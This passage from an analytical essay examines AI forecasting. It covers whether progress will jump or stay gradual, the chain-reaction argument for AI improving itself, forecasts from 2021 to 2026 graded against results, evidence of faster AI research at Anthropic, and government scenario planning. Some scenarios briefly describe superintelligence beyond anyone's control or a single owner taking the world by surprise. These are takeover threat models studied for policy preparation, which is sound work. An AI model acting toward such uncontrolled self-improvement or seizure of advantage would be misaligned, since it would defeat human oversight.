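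Aviation produced a jump in much the same way. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 was about as fast as the best ocean liners, but it could not cross an ocean. Planes kept getting faster and flying farther, but the record for crossing the Atlantic jumped suddenly in 1919, when the first non-stop flight was about four times as fast as the record-holding liner. Grace points out that someone watching rockets could have predicted the similar jump that came in 1957, when the first intercontinental missile flew. An analyst who wants warning of a sudden change in what AI can do should therefore also track the abilities it depends on.

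### AI that does AI research

The most important argument for an abrupt speed-up is that AI systems may take over improving AI. Yudkowsky compared this to a nuclear chain reaction. Suppose each improvement to an AI system enables it to find, on average, *k* further improvements. If *k* is below 1, the chain dies out after 1/(1 − *k*) improvements on average, counting the original. That is 2 improvements when *k* is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9, and 100 when it is 0.99. Once *k* passes 1, the chain can keep going until something else stops it. A slight gain in research ability near that threshold could therefore have a very large effect.

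Christiano's side can use the same numbers to argue that there would be warning. Before *k* reached 1, it would pass through 0.9 and 0.99, and people would notice that each new idea was leading to nine others and later to 99. This argument holds only if *k* rises slowly enough for people to react. If a new method took it from 0.5 to 1.5 in one step, they would have little to notice beforehand.

Progress could still be gradual after crossing the threshold, because its speed also depends on how long each round takes. If *k* were 1.1 and each round took six months, the number of improvements per round would double in a little over three and a half years. If each round took a day, it would double in just over a week. Rounds would stay long if experiments needed scarce computer chips or weeks of training, but would be shorter if an AI could make improvements by rewriting and quickly testing its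 own code.

AI Impacts objects more broadly that feedback loops are common and very rarely move fast enough, or far enough, to dominate the world. The group said it would find the argument strong given good reason to expect an unusually fast and persistent loop, or quantitative models of the loop that pointed to very fast growth. It wrote this by 2020, before AI agents could do much software engineering. Evidence about how much AI helps with AI research is now more directly relevant than the history of ships or bridges.

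A continuous speed-up could also let one company pull ahead. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* describes a scenario in which the leading AI companies stop publishing their discoveries and the best of them has a six-month lead. If innovation has become fast enough, those six months could bring as much progress as 15 to 150 years did during the Industrial Revolution. The leading company might then take the rest of the world by surprise, even though its own progress was continuous.

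### Is belief in gradual progress an instance of the trap?

A recent post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, applies the methods of intelligence analysis to AI. It describes an "AI progress mind-set", the assumption that AI will advance gradually and visibly enough for oversight to keep up. The post compares this to the belief, before the attacks of 11 September 2001, that a non-state group could not carry out a sophisticated surprise attack on the United States. It recommends structured analytic techniques to make the assumption explicit. The mind-set clearly resembles "expecting marginal change", though the post does not mention that term.

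The post is right that the assumption should be checked. The assumption combines claims that may not all hold, since progress could be gradual but too fast for regulators, or gradual but hidden inside companies. The post itself expects AI to improve itself slowly and gradually, without a sudden jump. It extrapolates from the trend in a software engineering test to estimate that AI could be doing most frontier AI research on its own between 2027 and 2030, which would be a large change produced by a continuing trend.

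Discovering that experts are biased toward predicting gradual progress is a reason to give their opinion less weight, but it can't make a jump more likely than you thought before you heard from them. Someone would therefore be wrong to argue that a jump must be likely because people believe in gradual progress only out of bias. Suppose you think there is a 10 percent chance of a jump, and then a panel of experts predicts gradual progress. If you believe such panels predict it 95 percent of the time when progress will be gradual and 30 percent of the time when a jump is coming, their forecast should lower your estimate to about 3 percent. If you then discover that the panel is biased and predicts gradual progress 90 percent of the time even when a jump is coming, your estimate should go back up to about 9.5 percent, close to where it began.

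Biases can also lead people to expect sudden change. A vivid story about a machine taking over the world in a weekend is easy to remember, and Friedman's survey of officials suggests that people overestimate the probability of a dramatic event when asked about it. If a psychological explanation were enough to refute the gradualists, it would also refute their opponents.

The charge of expecting marginal change also doesn't fit the leading gradualists. Hanson forecast an economy that doubles within weeks, and Christiano gave substantial probability to a fast takeoff, though he thought it less likely. The charge better fits people who hear "gradual" and conclude that next year's AI will be much like this year's, or that a government can safely wait for clear proof before preparing.

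Gradualists also rely on base rates, the same evidence that can justify an intelligence analyst's forecast of little change. Hanson argues in *Foom Debate, Again* that dozens of factors affecting growth have come and gone over the past few million years, but the overall growth rate has risen greatly, suddenly and permanently only three times. He concludes that one more factor, such as an AI's ability to redesign itself, is unlikely to cause a fourth such rise unless there is a special reason to expect it. Hanson calls this a weak prior, which seems fair for an estimate based on three events.

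Yudkowsky replies that base rates from other technologies may not carry over to AI. He calls such disputes "reference class tennis", because each side picks the past cases that suit it. Hanson compares AI to farming and industry, while the inventor Ray Kurzweil compares it to the steady improvement of computer chips. Hanson answers that forecasters should prefer categories that scholars have already tested on related problems, which in this case means the economics of growth. This sensibly limits the choice of comparisons, but it doesn't show that an economy will behave the same way if machines do the research instead of people.

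The history of explosives shows how extrapolating from past progress can fail. In 1935, a forecaster with a thousand years of data would have had good reason to expect the next explosive to be slightly stronger than the last. A few years later, a physicist who understood nuclear fission had a much better reason to expect a far larger increase, because the data described chemical explosives and the new weapon worked on a different principle. People who expect a sudden AI takeoff need a similar explanation of what would make AI different, with evidence that real systems work that way. Until they have one, the gradualists' base rate is a reasonable starting point, though it becomes less useful as direct evidence about AI research accumulates.

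## AI forecasts and planning tested by events, 2021 to 2026

Since 2021 several groups have made numerical forecasts of how fast AI would improve, and many of their deadlines have now passed. Most forecasts of scores on technical tests were too low. Forecasts of AI's effect on the wider economy were more accurate, and some of the boldest public predictions failed.

### Forecasts that were too slow

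In August 2021 the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt organised a forecasting contest that included MATH, a test of school mathematics competition problems. The best AI system at the time solved 6.9 percent of them. The forecasters expected 12.7 percent by June 2022 and 52 percent by 2025. Google's Minerva model reached 50.3 percent on 30 June 2022, about three years before the forecasters expected a score that high.

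In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for AI experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records at predicting world events. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 was 2.3 percent, and the experts' was 8.6 percent. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think reached the gold-medal standard in 2025 with 35 points out of 42, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). This counts in favour of the experts, who had thought a gold medal almost four times as likely, but it doesn't prove that 2.3 percent was a bad forecast, since events with that probability happen about once in 43 tries.

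In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) makes the broadest comparison, scoring 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised within six months typically took six to eighteen months. Todd joined a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute in August 2025 and included his own forecasts in the scoring.

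| Who made the forecast | Forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves an open maths problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054 | AI appears to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and had solved hundreds of other open problems by October |
| Todd, August 2025 or later | 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
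| Todd, August 2025 or later | 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Most forecasters | By the end of 2026, AI completes 80% of software tasks that take a person three hours | April 2026 |
| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic together earn $90bn a year by the end of 2026 | $100bn a year by July 2026 |
| Most forecasters | AI assists with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

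Todd had given AI only a 7 percent chance of solving such a maths problem by December 2027. But he and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now.

The misses are related. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful answers, works especially well in mathematics and programming because a computer can check the answers. A forecaster who underrated that method would have made forecasts that were too low on several rows of the table. Progress was also unusually fast during the 18 months, so the results are not evidence of how well the same people would forecast in a slow period.

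### Forecasts that were too fast

AI Forecast Ledger, an anonymous website, tracks prominent public predictions. By August 2026 it had settled five of its twelve, and only the one about the olympiad had come true. Geoffrey Hinton was wrong that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021. Dario Amodei of Anthropic was too early in expecting AI to write 90 percent of code, as was Sam Altman of OpenAI in expecting AI agents to join the workforce in 2025. Elon Musk wrongly predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Because the site picks the "loudest" predictions, it probably makes forecasters look more excitable than they are.

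A more careful test comes from *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) of how AI might go from automating programming to far surpassing people during 2027. That was their most likely year, though their median forecasts were somewhat later. In February 2026, two of them, Lifland and Kokotajlo, checked the scenario's predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* and found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. By July, new data had raised their preliminary estimate to 75 percent.

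One of the clearest shortfalls was on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software. The scenario predicted that scores would rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5 percent, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. But revenue was ahead of the scenario. Todd notes that Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year in September 2026, while the scenario's figure for the largest AI company at that point was $38 billion.

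AI has also been slower to take over whole jobs than to master tests. The research group Epoch AI gave models tasks from its own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The best two models met about two-thirds of the grading criteria (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). Epoch tested six newer models in November, and none met its standard for employees (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). So a forecaster could have greatly underestimated AI's test scores and still been right that most offices would look much the same in 2026.

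### Jump, bend or continuing trend?

The Remote Labor Index comes closer to real work than most tests. It gives AI agents 240 paid projects from the freelancing site Upwork, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept each result. Professionals took a median of 11.5 hours per project. When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. By July 2026 the record was 16.1 percent, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report. In November Anthropic reported that its new model, Claude Fable 5.2, had reached 41.3 percent.

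Whether 41.3 percent is surprising depends on how one extrapolates from the first two scores. In the table, July counts as eight months after the launch, and November as four months after July.

| Trend assumed from the first two scores | Score due in November 2026 | How far ahead 41.3% is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The score rises by the same number of points each month | 23% | 11 months |
| The odds of success grow by the same factor each month | 34% | 5 weeks |
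| The score keeps doubling at the same pace | 41% | On trend |

None of these gaps is close to the ten years of progress that AI Impacts requires for a discontinuity. The second row is the most sensible guide, because a score that kept doubling would pass 100 percent within about four months. By that measure, progress has been slightly faster than the earlier trend. The second-best score rose from 8.3 percent in July to about 21 percent in November, growing by roughly the same factor as the best score.

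But two scores are weak evidence of a trend, and the testing conditions changed between them. In July, a second AI reviewed each agent's work as a demanding client would and sent it back for correction. The testers also let the leading model spend up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for its rivals. Some of the rise therefore reflects better set-ups and bigger budgets.

The evidence of acceleration is stronger at Anthropic, where the testing organisation METR spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is an index that combines results from many tests. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is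 Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index grew 1.9 times as fast as in the earlier period, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

After a year at that rate, Anthropic would be about eleven months ahead of its old trend. That is far too little to count as a discontinuity, but the lead would grow each year the faster rate continued.

The size of the change is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that different ways of analysing the tests give 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate, and that including other companies' models gives 1.4. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power isn't the explanation, and guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

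Other curves also fit the data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could suggest a one-time jump when Anthropic released its Mythos model, with no other change in the pace of progress, but argues that the unreleased models rule this out. A commenter, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's data and found that a jump at Mythos fits well if the slope also becomes about 1.6 times as steep.

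The blogger nostalgebraist offers a less dramatic explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread begun in 2024. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length, and Anthropic's doubled in late 2025. Anthropic may simply have got the same benefit later, in which case each company sped up once and the industry's leading edge did not speed up twice. The lower figure of 1.4 for all companies fits this explanation, though METR suggests other reasons for it, such as Anthropic tuning its models less to the tests.

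The combined revenue of several companies can accelerate even when each company grows at a constant rate. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the leading AI companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. If one company starts with revenue of 9 and grows 3.5-fold a year, and another starts with 1 and grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year and 6.6-fold in the third.

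Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI's help with research does account for the doubling, the change inside the company must be much larger than the graph suggests. Progress comes from more computing power and better methods. If each used to contribute half, and only the methods improve faster, they must improve three times as fast to double the total. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, tripling the output without more computing power takes nine times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty and for ideas getting harder to find, Cotra suggests a speed-up of perhaps tenfold. Anthropic staff informally report about twelvefold.

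This reasoning could fail if the simple model behind it is wrong, or if researchers run into work that AI does badly. METR's tests give some reason to expect the latter. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. Choosing what to study is a large part of research, and it is hard to grade automatically.

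### Did the forecasters expect marginal change?

Some of the errors look like the trap of expecting marginal change. For example, the forecast that a MATH score would rise from 6.9 to 12.7 percent in a year stayed close to the starting score. Todd also admits to a version of the mistake people make with compound growth. He underestimated later gains because he had not appreciated that a rise from 2 to 4 percent on a test can represent as much progress as one from 10 to 20 percent.

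But several of these forecasters considered futures very unlike the present. The contestants who expected 12.7 percent on MATH also expected 52 percent by 2025, and Todd forecast 97 percent on FrontierMath in 2030. They were wrong about when the change would come. The superforecasters considered an olympiad gold medal because they were asked about it, and they judged it very unlikely. This was the same kind of error made by the estimators who dismissed the possibility of Soviet missiles in Cuba.

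Caution explains some of the rest. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so Todd often forecast a point halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. For example, a test score of 10 percent might reach 20 percent in a year on the slow trend and 40 percent on the fast one. Someone who thinks both equally likely might reasonably forecast 30 percent. That will be too low if the fast trend continues, but the forecaster can correct it once the trend is clear.

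Outsiders also work with old information, since companies use their best models internally before releasing them. This may be one reason company leaders' forecasts held up better. But those leaders also have a commercial motive for optimism, which would have made their forecasts badly wrong if progress had been slower.

Question wording probably matters too. The researchers who gave 2054 were thinking about an unsolved problem "like a Millennium problem", which some may have taken to mean the hardest problems in mathematics and others any open question that experts cared about. The survey also came before most of the progress in reasoning models, so it is weak evidence of what the same people would have answered a year later.

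The best evidence that the trap doesn't explain every forecasting error is that people who expected enormous change were surprised too. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) barely changed their forecasts in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. METR's finding came less than three months later. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from it that AI progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Their model had allowed for a large acceleration but put it too late, and even its most aggressive version had given less than a 4 percent chance of so large an effect by then. They now expect AI to be able to replace a company's human AI researchers at some point in 2027.

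### Planning for several futures

Planners can prepare for possible futures without knowing when they might arrive. In March 2025 the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, and Canada's Privy Council Office invited about thirty officials, AI researchers and industry representatives to a workshop in Ottawa. *AI National Security Scenarios*, a 2026 summary by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, sets out five scenarios based on three uncertainties: how fast AI improves, how well people can control it, and how many developers are at the frontier. In one scenario, AI stalls near its present level. In another, advanced but not fully human-level AI spreads through a fragile society. The other three involve superintelligence that is held by rivals, held by a single owner, or beyond anyone's control.

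Intelligence analysts learn this scenario method, and the report's instruction to ask "What if they occurred?" closely resembles What If? analysis. But the emphasis differs, because an analyst would work backwards to explain how each future came about, while the workshop's overview works forward to the risks and the policies that might address them.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota recommend that governments start preparing for human-level AI or superintelligence within five years. They also call for international agreements and capability thresholds above which developers would need permission to continue. These thresholds would work rather like indicators, but crossing one would trigger a rule as well as a warning.

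The organisers chose scenarios that would reveal neglected risks, so the fact that three of the five involved superintelligence doesn't indicate how likely it is. A reader could easily forget this, because people overestimate the likelihood of dramatic events they have just considered. Still, one of the exercise's five paths for AI progress was a possibility that many forecasters underrated, an acceleration driven by AI's growing role in AI research. About nineteen months later, METR reported signs of this at one company.

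In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, Chorev and Predd (2025) argue that policymakers could see many of the forces behind the Arab uprisings and Russia's invasion of Ukraine but had not planned for where those forces might lead. The essay urges national security leaders to be ready to change their plans for AI and to identify practical steps now, whether or not they believe the technology will advance quickly. RAND's summary of the essay names no structured technique, though the reasoning is close to high impact/low probability analysis. Despite its title, the essay argues for preparing for bad outcomes, which a leader can do without thinking them likely. That avoids part of Kent's objection to worst-case estimates, but it does not settle which preparations are worth making.

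RAND Europe's *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) reviewed expert surveys and trends, then looked for shortages of computing power, data or new methods that might halt progress. It concluded that human-level AI could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or earlier, and recommended that the president of the European Commission order a report on preparedness. Looking for such obstacles partly serves as a key assumptions check, because it tests whether the trend can continue.

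*Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (Langan Riekhof and Lin 2026, Hoover Institution) defines such a surprise as a technological development that unexpectedly overturns core planning assumptions and requires a major response. It recommends both better anticipation and a society resilient enough to cope when anticipation fails. The paper also sorts surprises into types, which analysts could use as prompts when checking their assumptions. One type is a surprise in timing, such as the first Soviet atomic bomb test in 1949, which came at least five years before American intelligence had expected it. Most of the failed mathematics forecasts were also wrong about timing.

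Langan Riekhof and Lin think the greater danger may lie in unplanned uses of a technology and in effects that take years to appear, as happened with the printing press. Forecasting panels rarely ask about these, because it is hard to write a question about a use nobody has thought of. Test scores and revenue are much easier to ask about, but a planner who watched only those could forecast AI's abilities accurately and still be unprepared for what people do with them.
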